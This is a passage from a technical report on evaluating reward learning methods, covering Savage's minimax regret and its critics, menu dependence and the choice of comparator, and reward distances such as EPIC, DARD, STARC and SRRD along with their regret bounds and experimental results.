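Maximin return ranks ignoring the answer above following it, because following it lowers the return under R3 by 0.04. Ignoring it lowers the return under R1 by almost 6. Savage's fix is to subtract the best return available in each column before looking for the worst case. No return under R3 can exceed 4, and after the subtraction, low returns there no longer make R3 the deciding case. The worst-case regret of ignoring the answer is then a hundred times that of following it.

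Savage also discusses a coin example from Hodges and Lehmann. Someone watches n tosses of a coin with unknown bias, then predicts the next toss with a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is the squared error. Part of the expected penalty is unavoidable, since even someone who knew the bias couldn't foresee the toss, and this part is largest for a fair coin. Minimising the worst total penalty therefore means always answering 1/2, however many tosses have come up heads. If the unavoidable part is subtracted first, the rule that minimises the worst case uses the tosses, and its worst case is 1 / (4(1 + √n)²). After 100 tosses that is about 0.002, compared with 0.25 for always answering 1/2.

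Savage gave Wald most of the credit for the repair. In the problems Wald considered typical, the right decision in each state had zero loss, so his losses were already regrets. In conversation, Wald called the new version Savage's invention and said he was tentatively sympathetic to it. Savage disliked the word "regret", which he found emotionally charged, and wrote "loss" instead.

### Doing without a prior

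The argument for minimax regret has three premises:

1. No prior over the possible states is defensible.
2. A loss should be measured against what was achievable in the state that turns out to be true.
3. A decision-maker should guard against the largest such loss.

Savage used a bet to argue against the claim that no prior is defensible. Someone is offered an even-money bet that American car makers will have abandoned the internal combustion engine by 1970. Accepting has a regret of 1 if the engine survives, and refusing has a regret of 1 if it doesn't, so minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to decide. Yet almost anyone in 1954 would have refused. Savage thought that if sceptics about priors would deny a probability to any event, they would deny one to this, and that people still know enough about it to choose.

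The shared example shows the same weakness. Suppose the data have reduced the probability of R3 to 1 in 1,000. The average regret is then 0.004 for policy A and 2.998 for policy B, but their worst-case regrets are still 4 and 3, so minimax regret still picks B. An evaluator can avoid this by dropping R3 from the set, which makes A the best policy, with zero regret. But dropping a candidate because it is improbable is a judgement about probability. In practice, minimax regret replaces a full prior with a cruder one that sorts reward functions into possible and impossible. The result can depend entirely on which ones the evaluator counts as possible.

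That crude prior is sometimes all that anyone can defend. Savage came to believe in personal probabilities, but he still saw a use for minimax regret when he was too unsure of his own probabilities to rely on them. Similarly, when a reward posterior comes from a doubtful model of human error, an evaluator may trust its seemingly precise probabilities only enough to rule out some reward functions.

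### Do differences in return measure regret?

The case for measuring losses against what was achievable is stronger. Manski, an economist, tests this requirement on medical treatment. A planner knows how often the standard treatment succeeds and has trial data on a new one. Under maximin, the planner must keep the standard treatment whatever the trial shows, because any rule that sometimes switches does worse than the standard treatment if the new one is bad. Minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever treatment had the higher success rate, so the trial results guide the choice, as most people would expect.

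Chernoff raised three objections to minimax regret in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954). One is that nobody had shown that differences in utility measure regret. For example, a fall in utility from 11 to 9 may not be as bad as a fall from 5 to 3.

There is a good reply if one person's utility is at stake. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory, utilities represent choices between gambles. Calling the two falls equal means only that the person is indifferent between an even chance of 11 or 3 and an even chance of 9 or 5, regardless of how anybody feels afterwards.

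A rule based on felt regret would differ from one based on the shortfall in payoff. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, assumes that people regret a choice only if they find out that another would have been better. In his example, there are three possible states. The first action pays $10, $10 and $2 in those states, the second pays $1, $30 and $1, and the third pays $4, $18 and $7. If the decision-maker always learns the state, the largest regrets are $20, $9 and $12, so the second action is best because its largest regret is the smallest. If the decision-maker learns only the payment, receiving $10 from the first action causes no regret, because that action may have been the right choice. The largest regrets are then $5, $9 and $12, and the first action is best. Outside benchmarks, nobody learns the true reward, so felt regret would be a poor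 way to score reward learning because it would leave out shortfalls that nobody discovers.

Chernoff's doubt is harder to answer when the unknown is the reward function. In Savage's problems, the states are facts about the world, such as a crack in a ladder, and one utility function values the results in all of them. In reward learning, each state is a different utility function. Choices between gambles under R1 don't show whether a point under R1 is worth as much as a point under R3. Multiplying every reward in R3 by k changes the worst-case regrets to 4k for policy A, 3 or k (whichever is larger) for policy B, and 6 for policy C. Policy A is best when k is below 3/4, B when k is between 3/4 and 6, and C when k is above 6. With an average, a change of probability can offset a change of scale. Minimax regret has no probabilities, so only the scale determines how much weight each reward function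 gets, and evaluators need to justify the scale they used.

### Guarding against the largest loss

Savage defended guarding against the largest loss by describing a conversation in which a colleague has a tip that some other act is better. Savage answers that he respects the tip, but that with the minimax act he can lose at most a known small amount, while the colleague's act might lose many times as much. He thought this would often end the discussion, provided the minimax act's maximum loss really is small. Observations that are easy to make can make it small. In the example above, one question to the user reduced the worst-case regret from 3, the lowest that any single policy could guarantee, to 0.06.

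One of Chernoff's objections to minimax regret is that an arbitrarily small advantage in one state can outweigh considerable advantages in others. Suppose the states are 100 candidate reward functions, and there are two policies to choose from. The first policy is 3 points better under 99 of the reward functions, and the second is 3.01 points better under the remaining one. The first policy's worst-case regret is 3.01 and the second's is 3, so minimax regret picks the second.

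A defender of worst-case regret can reply that counting reward functions implicitly assumes a prior. The 99 reward functions might be one possibility described in 99 slightly different ways, and without probabilities nobody can say that 99 descriptions deserve more weight than one. This is a fair reply for someone who has no idea which reward functions are more likely, but few people know that little.

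Savage's main example, which Hodges and Lehmann had published and attributed to Herman Rubin, is difficult to dismiss in that way. A statistician estimates the probability p of an event from n trials, with squared error as the loss. The ordinary estimate is the observed frequency, and the minimax estimate moves it slightly towards 1/2. With 100,000 trials, the minimax estimate has the lower expected error only if p lies within about 0.04 of 1/2, and even at 1/2 the ordinary estimate's expected error is only 0.64% larger. At p = 0.8 the ordinary estimate's expected error is about 36% smaller. Anyone who gives less than an 84% probability to p being between 0.4 and 0.6 should use the ordinary estimate. Savage accepted this as a valid objection and concluded that the minimax rule is "at best a rule of thumb".

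Evaluations of reward learning methods should consider more than the maximum regret. If two methods have worst-case regrets of 3.01 and 3 but their regrets differ greatly in other cases, the 0.01 difference is a bad reason to prefer one of them.

### When an added option changes the choice

Chernoff's remaining objection, which he considered very serious, is that under minimax regret, adding an option can change which of the old options is best. Suppose a policy D, with returns of 12, 0 and 0, is added to the shared example. The best return under R1 rises from 10 to 12, so the regret of every older policy under R1 rises by 2.

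| Regret with D available | R1 | R2 | R3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Policy B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Policy C | 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Policy D | 0 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

Adding D moves the choice from B to A, even though neither policy has changed and D has the largest worst-case regret of the four. This is called menu dependence. Savage compared it to a customer who was going to buy something else, hears that the butcher also has geese, and therefore asks for duck. It violates Chernoff's condition, which requires that a choice from a long menu remain a choice from any shorter menu that still contains it. Exercises such as *Decisions Under Ignorance* teach students to construct such violations.

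Allowing random choice doesn't remove the effect. Without D, the mixture with the lowest worst-case regret picks A a third of the time and B the rest. Adding D changes this to 42% A, 39% B and 18% D, so A overtakes B here too.

Only some added options can do this. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, point out that adding a dominated option, which is worse than some existing option in every state, leaves the existing options' regrets unchanged. D has an effect only because it is the best policy under R1. If it earned 10 there, it would change nothing, and it must earn more than 11 for A to overtake B.

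Gulko and Leung contrast this with a rule of their own, which scores each option by its margin above the worst option on the menu. Under that rule, adding a useless option can change which option ranks first. In the original table, B has the largest guaranteed margin, 2. If the table also includes a policy that earns nothing under any reward function, C has the largest, 4. They propose the rule partly to describe how people behave. In one experiment they cite, 36% of people chose a good pen over $6 in cash, and 46% did so when an ugly pen was also on offer. If the rule were used to score methods, anyone could change the ranking by submitting a broken system.

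Savage had two replies to the menu objection. The first was a retreat to saying that nobody claims minimax regret finds the best option, only that it is sometimes practical where "best" has no usable meaning. The second reinterprets the rule as a way for a group, rather than one ignorant person, to choose when its members must act together and share a utility function but disagree about the probabilities. Each member judges a proposal by how much it loses compared with the option they think best, and the group picks the proposal whose largest loss is smallest. Menu dependence seems natural for such a group. For example, a banquet committee that was about to agree on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck.

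The reply about groups fits some uses of reward learning, since the candidate reward functions may describe different users. But the rule has drawbacks that Savage admitted. It is "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or a thousand do. Members can gain by misreporting their views. And a compromise that everyone likes beforehand may no longer satisfy everyone once the evidence is in. Suppose that Peter is certain that 55% of voters backed a measure, Paul is certain that 45% did, and they must place one joint bet on the result after seeing 1,001 ballots. Both are happy to bet with the sample majority, since each thinks it has only a 0.08% chance of misleading them. Once they have counted the ballots, one of them is sure that a freak sample has made them lose the bet. Likewise, a method's worst-case regret averages over the data, so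 a low value doesn't mean that every user will be content with the resulting policy.

### Savage's turn to expected utility

By 1954 Savage had stopped looking for a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. His book starts from axioms about preference. One requires that a person can rank all acts consistently. Another, the sure-thing principle, is roughly that someone who would prefer one act to another if an event happens, and also if it doesn't, should prefer it without knowing whether the event will happen. People who satisfy the axioms act as if they had a prior and maximised expected utility.

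Chernoff showed that minimax regret doesn't rank options consistently across menus. Savage answered that a consistent ranking which respects the sure-thing principle practically amounts to having a prior, so anyone who refuses to have one should expect some inconsistency. Maximin return ranks options consistently across menus, but it violates the sure-thing principle. As Manski notes, Allais (1953) and Ellsberg (1961) then questioned whether people satisfy Savage's axioms and whether they should, so the turn to expected utility didn't end the dispute.

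### What the axioms allow

John Milnor, a mathematician, made the trade-off precise in *Games against Nature* (1954) by listing properties that a rule might have and showing which rules have them. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a later version. Both maximin return and minimax regret satisfy these conditions:

- The rule ranks all options on a given menu, without cycles.
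- The labels of the options and states don't matter.
- An option that is better in every state ranks higher.
- Tiny changes in the returns don't abruptly reverse a strict ranking.
- Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing.
- Tossing a coin between two equally good options is no worse than either.

Two further conditions separate the rules, one on adding options and one on mixing them. Maximin return is the only rule under which the ranking of existing options never changes when new ones are added or when every option is mixed with the same guaranteed payoff. Minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition on adding options, which requires the ranking to stay the same only if the new options are never the sole best in any state. But it satisfies a stronger condition on mixing, called independence, which requires the ranking to stay the same when every option is mixed with the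 same alternative, even one whose payoff varies from state to state. Stoye (2011) likewise found that independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin.

Independence is worth having, and maximin return lacks it. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether the chosen policy runs at all, and that on tails a human operator does the job instead, earning 0, 0 and 10 under the three reward functions. The choice of policy makes no difference on tails, yet the coin toss changes the lowest expected returns of A, B and C from 0, 3 and 4 to 4.5, 3 and 2, which reverses their ranking under maximin return. If regret compares each policy with the best policy under the same coin toss, every regret is halved and the ranking does not change. An evaluator who switches to maximin return to avoid menu dependence therefore introduces a different inconsistency.

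Menu dependence also helps to avoid a contradiction. Suppose three options have returns (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) across three states. Each of the first two options has the same return in the first two states, so those states can be merged, leaving (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ only in how the states are labelled. The second and third options also differ only in how the states are labelled. If both pairs are ties, and ties carry over from one pair to the next, then (0, 0, 1) ties with (0, 1, 1), even though the latter is never worse and is better in the second state. The philosopher Pettigrew derives this contradiction from plausible axioms for total ignorance in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*.

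Minimax regret avoids the clash when used to compare the options in pairs, because the first and third options on their own have worst-case regrets of 1 and 0. When all three options are available, the first and third tie, and the evaluator has to apply Wald's test of admissibility to remove the first. Two methods on a benchmark can likewise have the same worst-case regret although one is better everywhere else, so the evaluator needs to check the other columns when there is a tie.

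Puppe and Schlag add that the axioms single out these rules only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap, a condition that matters for learned rewards. If every payoff in one state is lower than every payoff in another, a rule can satisfy all the axioms and still ignore one of the states. The condition applies to minimax regret too, even though minimax regret only uses payoff differences within a state. If every policy is terrible under R3 and excellent under R1, the axioms don't determine how to weigh a loss under one against a loss under the other.

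Others have tried to remove or accommodate the inconsistency. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight properties that a rational criterion should have. None of the usual criteria has all eight. An iterated form of minimax regret does, but only in decision problems that meet certain conditions, and Nordbrock's examples show that these conditions can't be dropped. Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* allows for a person who both has beliefs about how likely the states are and is averse to regret. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) applies its axioms to what people choose from each menu, which suits minimax regret because the rule doesn't give a single ranking of all options.

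Manski accepts menu dependence as a drawback of minimax regret but still defends the criterion. He argues that it keeps the decision uniformly close to the best one, needs no prior, doesn't focus on the worst state as maximin does, and gives reasonable answers in many problems. He also reports a case in which Savage's original complaint applies again. If patients differ on a continuous measure, and the planner assumes nothing about how patients with similar values compare, minimax regret leads to a rule that ignores the data. No patient in the trial has exactly the same value as the next one to be treated, so the planner learns nothing about that patient from the trial. A reward learning method that assumes nothing about how rewards in similar situations are related would face the same problem.

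### Choices made in sequence

Menu dependence causes further trouble when a system makes several decisions in a row, because options disappear along the way. Suppose A, B, C and D are all available at the start, and minimax regret selects A when D is included. The system's first move then rules out D. If the system recomputes regret over only the remaining options, it switches to B. If it still includes D in the calculation, it continues with A.

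Halpern and Leung study this question in *Minimizing regret in dynamic decision problems*. Keeping the lost options in the comparison preserves the plan here, but two systems in identical situations can then choose differently because their lost options differ. For evaluation, it is simplest to compute regret once, over whole policies from the starting state, as the definition in this report does. The menu then consists of all complete plans and doesn't shrink as the system acts.

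### The choice of comparator

When scoring reward learning methods, whether the menu objection applies depends on the *comparator*, the return used as "the best achievable". If the comparator is the return of the optimal policy under each reward function, the menu is the set of all possible policies, which stays the same however many methods people submit. Adding a method then doesn't change the other methods' scores, so Chernoff's objection has no effect on the ranking.

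Measuring regret against an optimal policy requires finding one for every reward function in the set, which can be infeasible. A common substitute is the best return that any submitted method has achieved. With that comparator, the table above describes a leaderboard on which B ranks first until D is submitted, and A ranks first afterward. A team that had submitted A could take first place by also submitting D, although D ranks last.

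A new leaderboard entry can provide relevant information about the existing ones, since D's return of 12 shows that 12 is achievable under R1. If 12 is the optimum, then A had the smaller worst-case regret all along, and adding D corrected the ranking. But the next entry may reverse the order again. A policy that earned 9 under R3 and nothing otherwise would raise the worst-case regrets of A, B and C to 9, 6 and 8, which would put B back in the lead. A ranking based on regret against the best submission is therefore provisional until the submissions come close to the optimum under every reward function in the set.

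A fixed reference policy doesn't change when new methods arrive. Measuring shortfalls against it preserves the order of the averages but not the order of the worst cases, because the amount subtracted differs between reward functions. Measured against policy C, the largest shortfalls of A, B and C are 4, 1 and 0. Measured against policy A, they are 0, 3 and 6. The reference comes first each time because its shortfall against itself is zero, and a rival can match that only by doing at least as well under every reward function. A policy that is being compared should therefore never be the reference for worst-case regret.

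Using an imperfectly trained policy as the optimal comparator is risky for a similar reason. Suppose the best possible return under R1 is 12, but the evaluator's training run finds a policy that earns only 10. The evaluator reports worst-case regrets of 4 for A and 3 for B, when the true figures are 4 and 5, so B wrongly ranks ahead of A. The same error would have lowered both average regrets equally and left their order unchanged. Worst-case regret therefore requires much more accurate comparators than average regret does, and an evaluator who reports it should also publish each comparator's return, so that others can recompute the scores when someone finds a better policy.

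Even an exact comparator needs some care, because the optimal policy is chosen with knowledge of the true reward function. In the shared example without any data, no policy, even a randomized one, can guarantee an expected regret below 2, so 2 is the best possible worst-case regret, just as 1.33 was the best possible average. If one reward function in the set is almost impossible to identify from the data, every method will have a large regret under it, and the maximum may hide real differences between the methods under the other reward functions.

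## Reward distances that bound worst-case regret

Computing worst-case regret requires training an optimal policy for every reward function in the set, and one badly trained policy can reverse the ranking. A reward distance avoids this training by comparing how the learned reward R̂ and the true reward R score individual transitions, then summarising the differences in one number. For the better distances, a theorem bounds regret in terms of this number, so a small distance guarantees a small loss from optimising R̂ instead of R.

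The worst case is now over policies, with only two reward functions, R and R̂. It is the most return under R that someone could lose by using R̂ to choose between policies.

### How EPIC removes shaping

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first such distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first step strips out potential shaping, which changes a reward function's numbers but not its ranking of policies. Each reward becomes

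C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ E[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γ E[R(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are independent random draws from a distribution over states, and A is a random draw from a distribution over actions. E[R(s, A, S′)] is therefore the average reward for leaving s, taken over actions and next states. If shaping lowers the reward of every move out of s by Φ(s), it lowers this average by Φ(s) too, so subtracting the average undoes the change. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes a leftover constant. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping therefore become identical.

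The second step draws moves from a *coverage distribution* and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two converted rewards. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by 10 doesn't change the distance. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

### A two-state example

Suppose a robot is either away from its charger or docked. At each step it chooses to stay or switch, and the choice always succeeds. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends at the charger, but the learned reward is positive only when the robot switches from away to docked.

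| | Away → away | Away → docked | Docked → away | Docked → docked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R with shaping added | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Learned reward R̂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R after step one, shaped or not | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| R̂ after step one | −0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

The second row uses a Φ of 4 when docked and 0 when away. Its rewards look very different from the first row's, but step one converts both rows to the same numbers. Under R̂, the move from away to docked has a reward of 1. With all states and actions equally likely, the average reward is 0.5 for moves out of "away", 0 for moves out of "docked", and 0.25 for all moves together. The converted reward is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

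The last two rows have a dot product of 0.25 and Euclidean norms of 1 and 0.559, so their correlation is 0.25 / 0.559 = 0.447 and the EPIC distance is 0.53.

If the robot starts away from the dock, the best policy for R docks and stays, with a return of 2. The best policy for R̂ docks, undocks and docks again forever, because R̂ rewards only arrivals. Its return under R is 1.33, so its regret is 0.67, a third of the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies.

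### The regret bound and the coverage constant

Gleave and colleagues proved that an optimal policy π̂ for the learned reward satisfies

Regret(π̂; R) ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward. K is the coverage constant. It has to be large enough that K times the coverage probability of any move is at least the probability with which either reward's optimal policy makes that move at any given step. If these policies make a move that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the bound promises nothing.

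In the charger example there are eight combinations of state, action and next state, including impossible ones such as choosing to stay away and ending up docked. Uniform coverage gives each combination a probability of 1/8, while the two optimal policies make some moves with certainty, so K is 8. If we measure the size of R by its root mean square, the bound is about 95. No policy here can have a regret above 2, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful.

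The bound is looser in larger environments because, with uniform coverage, K can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for 100 states and 4 actions. Excluding impossible transitions would lower K, but Skalse and colleagues note in *STARC* that some of EPIC's theoretical results hold only if the coverage distribution matches the one used in step one, which pairs every state with every other.

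The bound is mainly useful for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does. This holds in any environment whose transitions the coverage distribution includes.

### Predicting returns in an unseen maze

Experiments can test whether moderate distances are informative about regret. In the two-maze experiment described earlier, Gleave and colleagues also measured each learned reward's distance from the true one, using only the first maze. The coverage came from either random actions or a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

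| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, mixed | Return, first maze | Return, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Inverse RL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inverse RL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
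| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Excluding Mirage, the distances separate rewards that work from rewards that fail, even in the maze that wasn't used to compute the distances. The evidence is thin because it comes from four learned rewards that fall into two groups with nothing in between. Within the good group, the reward learned from comparisons has the larger distance but did better in the unseen maze.

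Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat the method. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random actions rarely reach that spot and an expert never has a reason to go there, so with coverage from the expert alone the distance is 0.00005. The mixture gets around the wall and also strays from the direct path, which raises the distance to 0.397. A small EPIC distance therefore means little until the evaluator has checked where the coverage came from.

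Correlating the returns of whole episodes is simpler than EPIC, but it can place equivalent rewards far apart, because shaping changes an episode's return by an amount that depends on where the episode starts. In a task where a point moves along a line from random starting positions, this simpler method put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart, while EPIC put them less than 0.001 apart.

### DARD and the impossible moves

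EPIC's first step averages rewards over moves between all pairs of states, including moves that can't happen. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object that these impossible moves distort the average. For a home robot, they would include teleporting across the room. The training data contains no such moves, so the learned reward for them is arbitrary.

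Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), changes where the next states come from:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ E[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γ E[R(S′, A, S″)]

A model of the environment supplies S′, a state the robot could reach from s, and S″, a state it could reach from s′. Shaping still doesn't affect the result, and the second step is the same correlation as before. This only partly fixes the problem, because the last term pairs S′ with S″, and the robot may be unable to move from one to the other. That move is usually close to a possible one, though.

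Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers through moving obstacles; in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. One hand-written reward, "feasible only", matches a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and returns random noise on impossible ones. With coverage from random actions, the results were:

| Environment | Reward function | EPIC | DARD | Return |
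|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Feasible only | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| | Comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Feasible only | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| | Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC rates a good learned reward as almost unrelated to the true one. In Reacher, it puts the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD orders the rewards correctly in both environments, but a distance of 0.050 corresponds to a return of 82.3 and a distance of 0.064 to a return of 32.8, so nobody could have predicted such a large drop in return from the distances alone.

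The Bouncing Balls test also favours DARD by design, since Wulfe and colleagues chose input features that make a learned reward unreliable on impossible moves. They also report that DARD mostly measures noise when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, because all the moves available from one state then have nearly the same reward. This happened in the kind of maze on which Gleave and colleagues had tested EPIC.

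DARD also lacks a regret bound. Skalse and colleagues add that DARD can still assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy the same way, because impossible transitions can affect it.

### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that are all computed in the same steps. The first step, canonicalising, maps all reward functions that differ only in irrelevant ways to a single representative. Irrelevant differences include shaping and any change that leaves the average reward of every action the same. In the earlier example, STARC treats a reward of 10 in one of two equally likely states and 0 in the other as equivalent to a reward of 5 in both, whereas EPIC and DARD treat the two as different.

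One way to canonicalise, called VAL (Value-Adjusted Levelling), takes any fixed policy, for example random behaviour, and computes

c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ V(S′) ]

where S′ is the state that the action really leads to and V(s) is the return of the fixed policy from s. Shaping lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so it cancels. The second step divides the result by its size, or *norm*, to remove the scale. The third measures how far apart the two normalised rewards are.

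In the charger example with a random fixed policy, VAL produces the same numbers as EPIC's first step because random behaviour is equally likely to end in either state. If both later steps use the Euclidean norm, the distance is √(2 − 2 × 0.447) = 1.05, exactly twice the EPIC distance. On this scale, unrelated rewards are 1.41 apart and opposite rewards are 2 apart.

### Bounding regret from above and below

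Skalse and colleagues define worst-case regret more broadly than Gleave and colleagues do. They consider every pair of policies π₁ and π₂ where π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under R̂. Someone who trusts R̂ might switch from π₁ to π₂, and would then lose J(π₁; R) − J(π₂; R). Their worst-case regret, W, is the largest such loss divided by the gap between the best and worst returns under R.

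A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that W ≤ U × d for all pairs of reward functions, so a small distance guarantees a small loss. It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that W ≥ L × d for all pairs, so a large distance guarantees that some switch between policies would cause a large loss without lowering return under R̂. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance has both properties.

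Return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often a policy makes each move, so each policy is a point in a space of visit counts and each reward function is a direction in that space. The larger the angle between two reward functions, the more a policy change that increases return under one can reduce it under the other. STARC distances measure this angle up to constants, which is why they bound worst-case regret.

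Any two distances that are both sound and complete are equivalent up to constants, and the proof is short. Suppose d₁ has constants L₁ and U₁, and d₂ has L₂ and U₂. Completeness of the first and soundness of the second give

L₁ × d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂ × d₂

so d₁ is at most U₂ / L₁ times d₂. Swapping the roles gives the reverse inequality. (The definition of completeness covers the case in which the true reward makes every policy equally good, where W has no meaning.) Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. That is right about which pairs of rewards have a distance near zero, but constants can hide a lot of practical difference.

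EPIC has neither property. The charger example shows why it isn't sound. Suppose two rewards both give 100 for choosing to stay away and ending up docked, which is impossible. One also gives 1 for every step that ends at the charger, and the other gives −1. The two rewards are exact opposites on every transition that can happen, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. But the shared 100 dominates the correlation, so their EPIC distance is only 0.017. Their STARC distance is 2, the maximum.

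This doesn't contradict the bound of Gleave and colleagues, which multiplies the distance by the size of the reward, because the 100 makes that size large. Skalse and colleagues argue that the gap between the best and worst returns is a better measure, because it's the share of the achievable return someone might lose that matters. They seem right for evaluation, since a bound isn't much help if an event that can't happen loosens it.

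The broader definition also has a drawback, because W includes policies that no training run would produce. In the charger example, one policy docks and stays. Another docks with probability 2/3 whenever it is away and always undocks immediately. Both have a return of 1 under the learned reward, but their true returns are 2 and 1, respectively. Switching from the first to the second loses half of the possible range of true return, compared with a third for the policy that is optimal under R̂. Skalse and colleagues call their notion of regret fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

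### A test on 49,152 pairs of rewards

To compare the distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, drew 49,152 pairs of reward functions, and correlated each distance with regret. They used the narrower kind of regret, which involves only optimal policies, and averaged it over using each reward in place of the other.

| Way of removing irrelevant differences | Euclidean norm in both steps | Best choice of norms |
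|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| STARC (VAL) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With the same norms, VAL beats EPIC's conversion in 40 of 42 combinations. The advantage is smaller than the theory might suggest, and DARD with its best norms beats VAL with Euclidean norms. The highest correlation, 0.876, comes from a variant of VAL that removes only shaping and is therefore not a STARC distance. Among STARC distances, the correlation ranges from 0.707 to 0.873, even though they are all equivalent up to constants.

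The choice of reward pairs probably makes every distance look better than it is. The researchers drew two random rewards, moved from one to the other in 16 equal steps, and compared the reward at each step with the starting reward. Distance and regret both tend to grow along such a line, which may be why even the method that removes nothing reaches 0.618.

Large environments add estimation error. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance by sampling:

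| Compared with the true reward | Estimate | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping added | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reward with a second, lesser target | 1.26 | small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the correct order, but one is 0.90 where the true distance is 0, so the estimates can't be used in a regret bound. Independent noise in the two rewards would pull every estimate towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards, which fits all four rows. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise always adds to the distance, but that can't fully explain the errors because the estimate for the negative reward is too low.

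### One environment or all of them

EPIC and STARC give different distances partly because EPIC is designed to leave the environment's dynamics out of the calculation. Its distance can therefore bound regret in a deployment environment that hasn't been specified yet, as long as the coverage is broad enough. In the earlier grid example, the EPIC distance between the safe-path and cliff rewards is 0.27, although both rewards lead to the same behaviour on a dry floor.

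However, such a distance can't bound regret from below. Suppose the charger's latch breaks, so the robot ends up docked or away with equal odds whatever it chooses. Every policy now has the same return, and regret is zero for any pair of rewards, but the EPIC distance between R and R̂ is still 0.53. Gleave and colleagues use a similar environment to argue that no distance fixed in advance could do better, because it can't shrink to zero for every environment in which the choice of action turns out not to matter.

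STARC handles the broken latch correctly. Canonicalising makes both rewards zero everywhere, so their distance drops from 1.05 to 0. But each STARC distance applies to only one set of dynamics, so a small distance for the working charger guarantees nothing about the broken one or about any other change in the dynamics.

Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful limitation, since an evaluator can use the dynamics of the deployment environment, and VAL only requires sampling from them. That answers the objection when someone can simulate deployment, but for changes that nobody foresaw, only EPIC's looser guarantee is available. An evaluator with a list of plausible environments could compute a STARC distance in each and report the largest.

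### Extensions and uses since 2025

Data are often too sparse for any of these calculations. In a 10 × 10 grid there are at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and end, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) tests EPIC on rewards that differ only by shaping, which EPIC's first step should turn into the same number. The results were identical when the sample included every move, but had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the moves were missing and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

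Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), takes its averages over states that follow one another in the sample and adds four terms to cancel the shaping that remains. Under some assumptions about which moves are missing, the upper limit on the remaining error is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error in a given case, but SRRD also did better in experiments. The researchers used each distance to work out which agent a reward function belonged to, in settings from StarCraft II to hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. These experiments test how well a distance identifies similar rewards, which is related to how well it predicts regret but isn't the same thing.

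Nyanhongo and colleagues also object to the amount of computation STARC requires. VAL needs the returns of a policy from every state, and computing these can take about as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. The objection is somewhat valid in large environments, but VAL works with any fixed policy, so it avoids the risk that training fails to find a good one.

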